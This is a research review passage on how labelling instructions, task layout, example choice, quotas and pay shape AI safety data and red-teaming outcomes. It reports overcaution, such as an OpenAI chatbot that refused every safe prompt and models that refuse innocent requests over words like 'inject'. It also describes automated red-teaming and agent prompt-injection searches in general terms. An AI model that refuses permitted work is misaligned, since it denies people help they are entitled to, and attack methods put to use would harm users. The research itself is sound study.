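Some labels look wrong because developers use them to answer a question that raters weren't asked. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had an AI model check two widely used datasets. The model judged 82.2% of the "chosen" replies in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, because raters had picked the safer of two answers and often both were unsafe. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's data, it judged 87.2% of the "rejected" replies safe, because raters had often rejected replies for being unhelpful. A developer who takes "chosen" to mean safe and "rejected" to mean unsafe would train on thousands of misleading examples, even if every rater had followed the instructions.

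This also explains how estimates of label quality can seem to conflict. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels at 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 39% in Anthropic's data. The 1.4% is compatible with the 82.2% because a rater can correctly identify the safer of two dangerous answers. Kumar and colleagues filtered out the misleading pairs before training any of the models they compared, so their results don't show how much harm those pairs would have done.

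### A gap in OpenAI's instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also acknowledges that a chatbot may give advice on committing crimes, or refuse innocuous requests, when "instructions to labelers were underspecified". An early version of GPT-4, for example, declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes. The report doesn't measure how much of this behaviour came from the instructions.

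*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which OpenAI asked raters to rank answers to messages about self-harm. Some raters favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues argue that raters fall back on personal biases when instructions are vague, and that a chatbot trained on the resulting data may be overcautious or judgmental.

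A second incident in the same project is stronger evidence. The first chatbot OpenAI trained on its new human safety data refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. The company had asked raters to collect varied answers to each prompt and score them from 1 to 7, but had not said how many safe prompts needed a refusal with a low score. Only a third of them had one. The data therefore contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. The preference model then scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though the safety data made up only 1% of its training set.

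OpenAI repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal. The next chatbot refused about 16% of safe prompts. Because the researchers changed one feature of the data and then retrained, their result comes closer to showing cause and effect than most developers' accounts. The case is also unusual because the individual labels may have been correct, so checking inter-rater agreement would have missed the problem.

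### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI responded by moving most of the judging from raters to a model. Its method, which it calls rule-based rewards, starts with a written policy on which requests the chatbot should answer, refuse outright, or decline with sympathy. Researchers break the policy into propositions, which are simple true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticises the user". Rules then rank the possible combinations of these propositions. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a brief and polite refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal lower, and an answer that complies lowest.

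During training, a second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. The chatbot's reward is:

total score = preference-model score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The p values are mostly the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. The researchers used machine-written examples to set the weights so that the total score ranks answers as the rules require. In the main experiment, they had trained the preference model only on comparisons of helpfulness.

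The researchers did all the human labelling for these rules themselves, covering 518 completions, and used it to refine the grader's prompts. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. If the researchers find an ambiguity, they can reword a prompt and apply the change to all the data at once. With human raters, they might have to discard labels and collect new ones.

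Members of the research team then compared three chatbots without knowing which had written each answer:

| Safety data used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe prompts answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which weights safety and usefulness equally. The chatbot trained on human safety feedback scored lower than the one trained without safety data because it refused so many harmless requests. A developer more worried about harm could still reasonably prefer the chatbot trained on human feedback, because it avoided unsafe content 99.8% of the time in an automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, compared with 96.0% for the chatbot trained with rule-based rewards and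 69.3% for the one without safety data.

The difference between 97.1 and 91.7 is weak evidence about the effect of vague instructions. The raters who gave the human feedback had been labelling similar prompts for months under detailed guidelines, and OpenAI had already fixed the gap that made its first chatbot refuse everything. The two methods also use judgements differently. The grader scores each new answer directly, while the raters' choices train a preference model that then scores the answers. To isolate the effect of instructions, OpenAI would have had to give one group of raters vague guidelines and a similar group detailed ones, have both groups judge the same answers, and train otherwise identical chatbots on the two sets of judgements. Researchers have run comparable tests with simpler classifiers.

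Graders also make mistakes. Meta's *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models on safety and other judging tasks, using items chosen as likely to be difficult. The models changed 2–9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated a question or altered it trivially, and 25–71% when the researchers pushed back with scripted objections. Nobody normally argues with a grader during training, so the lower range is more relevant here. Scattered reversals at that rate would do limited damage, unlike a rule that the grader consistently misreads.

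OpenAI has since changed how it wants a chatbot to handle doubtful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method behind GPT-5, which penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards safe partial help. Such help is close to the skilled reply that Anthropic's early data lacked. Under this method, a harm label has to record how severe the harm is and how much safe help was possible, as well as whether to refuse.

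### Needless refusals in more recent experiments

The labelling method can change how often a trained chatbot refuses harmless prompts, even when the prompts and answers stay the same. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) labelled the same pairs of answers in two ways. For one set of labels, a language model chose the preferred answer directly. For the other, the same model recorded facts about each prompt and answer, and written rules turned these into a preference. The chatbot's rate of refusing harmless prompts differed by about 5 percentage points depending on which set it was trained on. The experiment was small, and AI supplied both sets of labels, so it can't show how much human error contributes.

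When Lyu and Rahmani tested the labelling model on 200 prompts, it produced no usable record for eight, all harmful prompts about self-harm. A developer who dropped such failures would lose data on one of the most sensitive topics.

The harmless examples in safety training data can matter as much as the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes experiments with Llama and Qwen models on words that a chatbot comes to associate with danger. Some of these words, such as "inject" and "execute", are also ordinary terms in database programming. When the researchers trained the models on harmful requests and about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples, the models still refused many innocent requests. Training with 248 harmless examples that shared features with the harmful requests gave a better balance between safety and usefulness.

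## Experiments on the wording and layout of the task

Researchers have randomly assigned raters to different versions of the same task. The evidence on red-teamers is less direct, because it comes from AI models used in place of red-teamers and from people who wrote test questions rather than attacks.

### The same tweets in five layouts

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the arrangement of questions on a screen affects the answers. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and had them judge 3,000 tweets for hate speech (language that expresses hatred towards a group or humiliates its members) and for offensive language (highly offensive language that falls short of hate speech). A tweet could contain both. All the raters read the same definitions and examples, could look up the definitions at any time, and earned a fixed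 hourly wage. Each judged up to 50 tweets in one of five layouts, which the researchers assigned at random:

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
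| All tweets for offensive language, then the same tweets for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Raters using the fourth layout applied the hate speech label 25% more often than raters using the first, although they saw the same tweets and definitions. A developer could easily change the layout for convenience without realising that this also changes what raters label as unacceptable.

The effect might be smaller on ordinary material. The researchers chose the tweets to vary in how much earlier raters had agreed on them, and those raters had disagreed on almost two-thirds of the sample. But red-teaming also produces many borderline answers, so the experiment is still relevant to safety data.

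Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. It produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Some raters may have ticked hate speech, the first box that fitted, and moved on. Others may have exaggerated the difference between the two categories because they saw them side by side. The researchers could not separate these explanations and wish they had included a version with the buttons in reverse order.

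Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, from 2022, in which raters labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, but only 33.8% or 35.4% when the questions were on separate screens. The one-screen layout had the opposite effect in the later experiment. Layout evidently affects the labels, but a developer can't tell from these results which one to use.

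Kern and colleagues suggest using a mixture of the five layouts rather than any single one. Each layout would still have its own bias, but the raters' mistakes would no longer all have the same cause.

### Labels given first and labels given second

In three of the four comparisons, raters applied a label less often when its question came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters who had already judged 50 tweets may have been bored or tired when they went through them again, but they did not test this hypothesis.

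Fatigue doesn't explain well why raters labelled fewer tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came second. With two screens per tweet, raters answered the second question moments after the first, so they were about equally tired for both. They still labelled 28.2% of tweets as hate speech when that question came second, against 29.6% when it came first. The drop was nearly as large as in the layouts with two passes through the tweets (31.8% against 33.5%), where fatigue had time to build up. Question order could therefore account for most of the difference.

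The offensive language labels fit the hypothesis better. Order made almost no difference with two screens per tweet, but with two passes the share fell from 59.0% to 54.4% when offensive language came second. This drop may not be due to tiredness alone, because raters on their second pass had already read every tweet and answered a related question about it. Some may have felt that a tweet they had marked as hateful didn't need a second label. Giving raters new tweets for the second pass would remove this problem.

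A lower share of labels also doesn't necessarily mean lower quality, because nobody knows how many of these tweets "really" contain offensive language. The raters might have been overzealous at the start rather than careless at the end.

### What classifiers learned from each layout

Kern and colleagues also compared models trained on labels from the different layouts, a kind of comparison that OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards lacked. They used BERT, a small language model that researchers often train to recognise hate speech. For each layout, they trained it on the labels for 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on the other 750, repeating the training ten times.

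The classifiers' accuracy varied by only a few percentage points. Against test labels pooled from all five layouts, they scored between 77.2% and 80.2% on offensive language and between 68.1% and 70.4% on hate speech. Each score is the average of a classifier's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. Training on the one-screen labels produced the lowest score for offensive language.

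The classifiers differed more in which tweets they flagged. On offensive language, the four trained on separate-screen labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90 with one another, but only 0.68 to 0.75 with the one-screen classifier. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Two safety filters with similar accuracy scores could therefore block noticeably different messages because their developers had arranged the questions differently. It is unknown whether today's much larger models would inherit the difference to the same degree.

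### AI raters can shift in the opposite direction

Three years later, several of the same researchers had seven language models rate the 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of the task (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*). The versions differed in whether the model answered the two questions together, whether it received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence.

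Task design affected the models' labels more than layout had affected people's. Across the five human layouts, the standard deviation was 3.3 percentage points for the share of tweets labelled as offensive language and 2.7 for the share labelled as hate speech. Across the six AI versions that did not ask for confidence, the standard deviations were 4.6 and 5.1 points. The comparison is rough because the AI versions weren't identical to the human layouts.

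The same change to the task could also affect people and models in opposite directions. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about 6 percentage points, but raised the models' share by about 2.7. The models also differed from one another. Showing tweets in batches of six led three models to apply the hate speech label more often and four to apply it less often.

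A developer could easily overlook this instability, because a model run twice on the same version gave nearly the same labels (a median kappa of 0.91) and would have passed an ordinary consistency check. When the researchers changed the version, agreement fell to 0.76. Reiter and colleagues conclude that experiments on people cannot predict how a given model will respond to a change in the task. Presumably, experiments on models cannot predict how people will respond either, which is a problem for research that uses AI models to learn about human red-teamers.

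### People copy the examples in their instructions

Red-teamers write as well as judge, and the examples in their instructions may influence what they write. The best evidence for this comes from a different task, writing questions for benchmarks that test how well models understand language. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 of these benchmarks in *Don't Blame the Annotator*. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions that contained about eight examples on average. For each benchmark, the researchers identified the most common phrasing among the examples, such as "How long" at the start of a question, and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions.

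On average, 73% of the examples shared the same phrasing, and so did about 60% of the workers' questions. Sometimes the phrasing was even more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. In Quoref, which tests whether models can work out whom or what a passage refers to, 36% of the examples in the instructions contained the phrase "What is the name", compared with 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. The phrasing became more common in this way in five of the benchmarks, although their instructions contained relatively many examples. Adding more examples may therefore help little if they resemble one another.

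The overlap could have an innocent explanation, since people writing about the duration of events will often begin with "How long" anyway. Parmar and colleagues therefore collected questions from ten graduate students for two of the tasks, with and without examples:

| Task | Common phrasing, no examples | Common phrasing, with examples | Different phrasings, no examples | Different phrasings, with examples |
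|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of events ("How long") | 38% | 68% | 10 | 4 |
| Whom or what a passage refers to ("What is the name") | 8% | 32% | 9 | 5 |

The 38% in the first row shows that the task itself accounts for some of the repetition. But the examples seem to have added 30 points in one task and 24 in the other, and greatly reduced the number of different phrasings. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but they were students of language processing, who should if anything be more alert to this kind of copying than crowdworkers.

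The researchers then trained models only on questions with the common phrasing. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller models scored an average of 55.9 out of 100 on new questions with that phrasing and 42.2 on new questions without it. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap, with averages of 56.4 and 52.4. Larger models had smaller gaps, but the averages exaggerate their advantage because there was no larger-model result for the benchmark with the widest gap.

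That benchmark, DROP, tests reasoning with numbers, and many of its questions ask how many points, yards or touchdowns there were in a game. A model trained only on these questions scored 75.7 on new questions of the same kind and 31.8 on the others. A model trained on the full set scored 76.0 on the first kind and 78.9 on the others. The first model therefore did badly on the other questions because it had learned too narrow a version of the task, not because they were inherently harder.

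Safety data could have the same flaw if red-teamers imitate the attacks in their instructions. The chatbot would learn to resist that style of attack, and testing it on attacks from the same red-teamers would make it look safer than it is. In the 14 benchmarks, the common phrasings made up about 62% of the test questions, which would have hidden much of the weakness.

Feffer and colleagues reprint the instructions from Anthropic's 2022 program, in which two of the four sample topics concerned cultural stereotypes and extremist views. These examples may help explain why so many of the attacks were about discrimination and hate speech, although workers may just have thought of those topics first anyway.

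### How red-teaming instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues looked for features of instructions worth testing by comparing the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods they reviewed, and identified thirteen. Some concern the text itself: how narrowly it specifies the subject, how long it is, whether it includes examples, whether it defines harm, and what it permits. Others concern the people and the system: what expertise the organisers require, which system red-teamers attack and through what interface, and whether they also judge the answers. The remaining five are how the organisers measure success, what format they want for the results, how much time or how many attempts they allow, whether everyone works at the same time, and what reward they offer.

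Organisers tend to tell human attackers what they must not do, such as deleting data on a live system. But developers of automated methods often tell the attacking model that no legal or ethical limits apply, probably because it might otherwise refuse.

### Testing instructions on simulated red-teamers

Feffer and colleagues then took five texts that real organisers had given to people:

| Source of the text | Words | Includes examples | Defines harm |
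|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 program | 169 | Yes | No |
| Facebook's Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 138 | No | Yes |
| A study of stereotypes in Korea by the university KAIST | 73 | No | No |
| A Gray Swan study with cybersecurity professionals | 159 | No | No |
| The 2025 prize contest on AI agents | 373 | Yes | Yes |

A language model rewrote each set of instructions to target one of three domains (physical harm, psychological harm, or loss of autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only the domain, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed added the example of making a particular poison. This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same model wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them with a standard automated method. The researchers sent every attack to five target models, which made 22,500 attempts, of which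 20,812 were usable. Another AI model rated each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The result for detail is the most likely to be causal, because the researchers controlled the level of detail and combined every level with every text. However, the effect differed by category, which the averages don't show. More detail reduced the success rate for physical harm (14.6%, 13.1% and 12.5%) and for autonomy (19.2%, 18.9% and 15.3%). For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%.

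Results for GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, suggest one reason. Attacks on it succeeded 13.9% of the time under broad instructions about physical harm, but only about 5% of the time under the two more specific versions. Naming a severe harm may have led to attacks on the subjects that the model's developer had guarded most heavily.

The levels of detail also differed in subject. In the autonomy domain, the least detailed version was about people's ability to make their own decisions, the middle one was about copyright and other intellectual property, and the most detailed asked for a long passage from a particular novel. A chatbot may have stronger safeguards on one of these subjects than on another, so the results can't be used to isolate the effect of detail.

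### Why the effect of examples is uncertain

Feffer and colleagues did not assign examples, definitions or length in the same way. They kept the examples and definitions already in the original texts, so the result for examples compares two texts with three others that also differ in many other ways. They acknowledge this limitation.

The results for examples and definitions also depend on some of the same texts. The contest text has both features, so it counts towards both the 21.7% average for examples and the 15.1% average for definitions. The other text with examples is Anthropic's, and the other with definitions is Facebook's. If each text contributed the same number of attacks, Anthropic's text outperformed Facebook's by 2 × (21.7 − 15.1), or about 13 percentage points. This one gap makes examples look helpful and definitions look harmful. But Facebook's text also had a 30-word limit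 on messages and a rule against clearly offensive wording, either of which could have weakened the attacks.

When the researchers repeated the simulation with a stronger attacking model, both effects were in the same direction as before. But neither was statistically significant on the main test once the analysis allowed for other differences between the five texts (p = 0.083 for examples and 0.182 for definitions). Both were highly significant without that allowance, which the researchers dropped because five texts are too few to separate the effect of a feature from the effect of the text that contains it. This is a fair technical reason, but having so few texts also means that even thousands of attacks can't settle whether examples help.

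Length had the strongest association with success in the main experiment, but it too varied with the source text. Length made no detectable difference when the target was a frontier model (p = 0.328).

### How much the instructions mattered

Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the model under attack. In their analysis, a typical change of risk domain multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, the change of domain would raise it to about 20%, and the change of model to about 21%.

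The comparison depends heavily on which models the researchers attacked. The five targets were open-weight models with similar vulnerability. Adding a much better defended frontier model raised the estimated variation between targets, and the factor of 1.31 became about 5.7. The choice of model therefore matters far more than the instructions when one model is much better defended than the other.

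If two developers report success rates of 17% and 20% for similar models, the difference could come entirely from what they told their red-teamers to look for. Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate cannot be interpreted without knowing the instructions red-teamers were given, and this seems right for small differences.

None of this establishes how people would respond. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm lowers success because it may trigger a safety refusal. Human red-teamers haven't been trained to refuse, and a definition might help them by making the goal clearer. An effect can even run in opposite directions for people and models, as it did with human and AI raters. Feffer and colleagues present the simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not as a substitute for them.

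Even if definitions reduced people's success rate, that would be a poor reason to remove them, because an attack that succeeds by an undefined standard is hard to label and learn from.

### The trade-off between yield and variety

Feffer and colleagues associated examples with a larger share of successful attacks, while Parmar and colleagues found that examples reduced variety. Both can be true, because copying an attack that works should produce more successes but make the attacks more alike. Neither study shows this trade-off directly, because Feffer and colleagues did not measure variety and the questions in Parmar and colleagues' study weren't attacks.

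Research on automated red-teaming has measured both how often questions succeed and how varied they are. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a model at DeepMind to write questions that might provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. When the model was given no examples, 3.7% of its questions succeeded. The researchers then trained it to maximise success. In the most aggressive version, more than 40% of the questions succeeded, but 78% of all the questions contained the word "invisible", because the model mostly repeated one type of question that worked.

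Adding examples had a milder effect. Each time the model wrote a question, the researchers showed it five earlier ones, drawn at random from a large pool with a preference for those that had worked. Yield rose and variety stayed about the same. *No Offense Taken* (2023) describes a similar experiment with smaller models. Examples also raised yield there, but they made the questions repetitive. After further training on those questions, one model used the same sexual word in 83% of its output. The different outcomes suggest that the choice of examples and the later training matter as much as whether examples are used.

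Newer systems still face a trade-off between success rate and variety. *AutoPI* (2026) tested two ways of searching for attacks on AI agents, giving each the same number of attempts. A search that stayed close to a strong example broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 of 34 known techniques, while a broader search broke 42.9% using 31. The first search is more useful for estimating how often a focused attacker would succeed, while the second is more useful to a developer who wants a list of weaknesses to repair.

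Variety may also help later. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that rewarding an attacking model for variety slightly reduced its success on the kinds of harm it had trained on, but increased its success on unfamiliar kinds. In another configuration, however, adding the reward made the training collapse.

Developers don't always have to give up variety to get more successful attacks. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite attacks from the point of view of different characters, including a political strategist and a yoga instructor. This raised the success rate compared with an established automated method while keeping the prompts diverse, although the size of the gain depended on the character.

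There is less evidence about people. Deng and colleagues also watched 11 industry practitioners write their own characters and use them to develop attacks with an AI assistant. The assistant's suggestions prompted them to try approaches they would not have thought of. Practitioners who wrote in the first person were more reluctant than those who described someone else to make the content more harmful. The study was too small to settle the question, but if this pattern holds more widely, instructions to "imagine you are" a certain user could yield milder attacks than instructions to describe what that user would do.

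Crowdworkers' ideas seem to become more varied when the material that inspires them is more varied. *Directed Diversity* (2021) found this with people who wrote motivational messages after reading sample phrases. Irrelevant phrases seemed to reduce variety slightly, perhaps because people who couldn't make sense of them had to find their own inspiration. This is a reason to give red-teamers examples that differ widely but still fit the task.

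Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a growing pool of diverse examples from earlier work and showing each worker a different random selection. This resembles the method Perez and colleagues used to raise yield without losing variety, so it is reasonable to try with human red-teamers. It would discourage copied phrasing, but it can't introduce a subject that no earlier worker thought of. Red-teamers shown attacks from Anthropic's 2022 program, for example, would never have got the idea of asking for malicious code from them, so someone outside the group would have to add it.

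## Measurements of speed, pay and long sessions

A quota limits how long a person can spend on each item. Suppose a rater must judge 60 conversations an hour, each 400 words long. Reading one at 240 words a minute takes 100 seconds, but the quota allows only 60 seconds. The rater has to skim, work unpaid overtime, or look for items that need less attention. A red-teamer with a target number of attacks can save time by rewording one that has already worked, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did when the company paid them per task.

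### Traces that haste would leave

Each of these shortcuts should leave a trace in the records, but something harmless could leave the same trace:

| Response to a quota | Trace in the records | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading less of each item | Less time per item, and almost as little on long items as on short ones | Practice |
| Taking the first plausible answer | More labels that match a suggested answer or the first option on the screen | The suggestion is usually right |
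| Repeating a label | Longer runs of identical labels | Similar items came one after another |
| Reusing prompts | Near-copies from the same person | The attack exposes a weakness that several models share |
| Avoiding slow or ambiguous cases | More skipped items, and fewer labels that require an explanation | The rater lacks the expertise to judge them |

Records alone can therefore rarely prove that a quota caused a problem. An experiment could, but nobody appears to have published one that randomly assigned different quotas to red-teamers or to people labelling harm. Feffer and colleagues' simulations don't show how quotas affect people, because they held time and attempt limits fixed and used unpaid AI attackers.

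The experiments closest to safety labeling asked people to identify dog breeds, decide whether a wheelchair user could enter a building, check figures in company reports, or find names in tweets. Most of these tasks have a correct answer, so researchers could count errors. Harm labels are more open to dispute, and the material is more unpleasant.

### What happens when people see less

In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 people to see photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds each. After the photograph disappeared, they could take as long as they liked to choose one of ten breeds. Average accuracy was 88% at 0.1 seconds, 98% at 1 second and 96% at 2.5 seconds, counting two very similar terriers as one breed. With ten people in each group, the drop from 98% to 96% may be chance. Lim and colleagues suggest boredom as the cause, and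 four people in the 2.5-second group complained about having to wait.

The shortest limit reduced accuracy more for some photographs than for others. When the dog was small or far away, accuracy was 69% at that limit, compared with 95% at 1 second. Similarly, a hurried rater of safety data might judge the opening of a long answer correctly but never reach a harmful detail near the end.

Combining several people's answers seemed to remove most of the errors. Lim and colleagues repeatedly drew three people from the 0.1-second group and kept only the photographs on which the three agreed strongly enough. The resulting labels were 99.6% correct, but only 161 of the 250 photographs passed this test, compared with 212 in the 1-second group, so the improvement came largely from leaving out difficult ones. Lim and colleagues recommend showing those again with more time or to more people. A developer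 who discarded them would lose many of the borderline cases that a safety classifier most needs to learn.

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers judge whether documents were relevant to a search query. Time limits improved the workers' agreement with editors' judgements, and the best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document. A moderate limit may help by keeping workers from switching to something else.

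Neither experiment imposed a quota in the usual sense. A time limit on each item reduces the time raters can spend on difficult items but doesn't affect easy ones. A rater with an hourly quota can spend three minutes on a difficult conversation, but must then rush through others. Unlike a limit on each item, an hourly quota therefore gives raters a reason to avoid difficult conversations.

### Slow answers and slow raters

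Lim and colleagues compared answer times in CIFAR-10H, an existing set of labels from people who had sorted small pictures into broad categories without a time limit. Wrong answers took longer on average than right ones for 2,425 people, and the reverse was true for only 118. This is the opposite of what we would expect if haste caused errors.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured time in a harder task. They recruited 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written these figures themselves so they could decide which ones were wrong. Each participant checked ten tables. Right and wrong decisions both took an average of 55 seconds, and a person's total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). But when the researchers controlled for demographics, attitudes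 to AI and the experimental conditions, people who spent longer were more accurate. They caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

These results can all be true, because how long a rating takes depends on both the item and the rater. For example, a careful rater might spend 10 seconds on easy items and 30 on hard ones, with error rates of 1% and 20%, while a hasty rater spends 5 and 15 seconds, with error rates of 5% and 40%. Each makes more mistakes on the items that take longer, yet the slower rater is more accurate on both kinds. Pooling their answers can hide both patterns.

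A developer who deletes the fastest answers may remove correct answers to easy items. Comparing raters on the same items would be more informative, but it can't prove that making a hasty rater slow down would help, because careful raters may be better at the task for other reasons.

### Bonuses for accuracy

Researchers have also tried paying raters to be more careful. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024), 307 people judged whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. The experiment randomly varied the instructions and whether raters could earn a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50, for getting at least eight out of ten randomly chosen answers right.

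| Condition | Accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| General standard only | 74.9% | 2.56 seconds |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | not significantly different from full rules |
| Full rules | 85.6% | 2.95 seconds |
| No bonus (all instructions) | 78.2% | 2.47 seconds |
| Bonus (all instructions) | 80.1% | 3.14 seconds |

The bonus made people spend 27% longer on each image but raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Of the three instruction groups, only raters given the full rules showed a statistically significant gain, reaching 86.7% accuracy with the bonus. Extra effort presumably helps most when people know what to look for.

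Raters given the full rules had an advantage partly because one of the researchers had used those rules to set the correct answers. The general standard only required that a wheelchair user could enter without help, while the full rules also required ramps to have a handrail. A rater with only the general standard could reasonably accept a ramp without a handrail and be marked wrong. Safety labels can have the same problem. If a company pays raters a bonus for matching an answer key but does not explain its policy, the bonus partly rewards them for guessing the policy.

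Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect from a bonus. They offered half of their participants £0.75, on top of £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10%, so the offer was worth only about 7.5 pence per person on average. In the experiment by Laux and colleagues, someone who was right 75% of the time had roughly a 53% chance of passing the test, assuming all images were equally difficult, so the bonus was worth about £1.60 on average. The contrast between the two results may therefore reflect the size of the bonuses more than whether bonuses work.

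The smaller bonus may also have had a limited effect because some errors were hard to catch. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or altered figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions. People might compare digits again for more money, but the money wouldn't help them understand an unfamiliar definition.

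Such experiments are hard to compare because there is no standard bonus. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews 88 papers on people making decisions with AI, 47 of which mention both base pay and a bonus. Researchers usually set the maximum bonus by rule of thumb.

### Rewards for volume and the cost of an extra step

The closest experiment to a throughput target was a contest in *Beyond monetary incentives* (Feyisetan and Simperl, 2019). Crowdworkers spent a fixed period marking the names of people, places and other entities in tweets. A live leaderboard ranked them by how many tasks they completed and by an estimate of quality. Only the top one, five or ten workers received payment.

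The contests produced labels about twice as fast as an earlier version of the task without a contest or time limit. Workers weren't randomly assigned to the two versions, so other differences could have contributed to the speedup. The researchers found no significant overall loss of quality, but warn that quality might suffer for some types of labelling. Paying a larger number of contestants increased output, especially from those at the top. In a red-teaming program, this could make the data even more dependent on a few prolific people. Workers also tended to leave when they thought they would not win, whereas an employee with a quota may have to carry on.

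A quota could also push raters towards the label that takes the least work. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher before adjusting for other factors (68% against 66%), but no different afterwards.

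This shift does not show up in overall accuracy. Suppose a safety rater can mark an answer safe with one click but has to choose a category and write an explanation to mark it harmful. The extra work could lead to more missed harms and fewer false alarms without increasing the total number of mistakes. A quota would probably strengthen the effect, because every explanation takes time the rater needs for the next item. The experiment by Beck and colleagues had no time pressure, so the effect of a quota is an inference. Requiring an explanation for both labels would remove the imbalance but slow everyone down.

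Time pressure may also make people rely more on suggestions. Beck and colleagues cite 2022 research by Rastogi and colleagues, which found that people working with AI anchored more on its initial suggestion when they had less time to decide. In safety work, if an AI judge proposes a label for people to check, several hurried people can agree because they all accepted the same suggestion.

### A decline in late batches

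*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analysed how three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students were native speakers and were paid by the hour. After training, they labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets over roughly ten weeks.

Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The researchers used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement according to the number of possible labels. With five labels, chance agreement is 20%, so pairs of students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. The overall kappa was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale, so calculating only that figure would have hidden the decline.

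Labelling speed did not predict the fall in agreement. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but speed increased most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most steeply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after speed had levelled off. The students also took about as long to label tweets they agreed on as tweets they disagreed on.

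Runs of identical labels gave a better warning. Their average length rose from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students were labelling on autopilot. But longer runs also occur when one label becomes more common. If successive labels are independent, the expected length is:

average run length = 1 / (1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²))

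Each p is the share of one label. The finished dataset is about 42% neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.56. A batch with 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive tweets would give 1.77, even if the students read every word. A change in the tweets could therefore account for much of the increase, but not easily for all of it, because all three students labelled the same tweets and only two of the students showed a clear and consistent trend.

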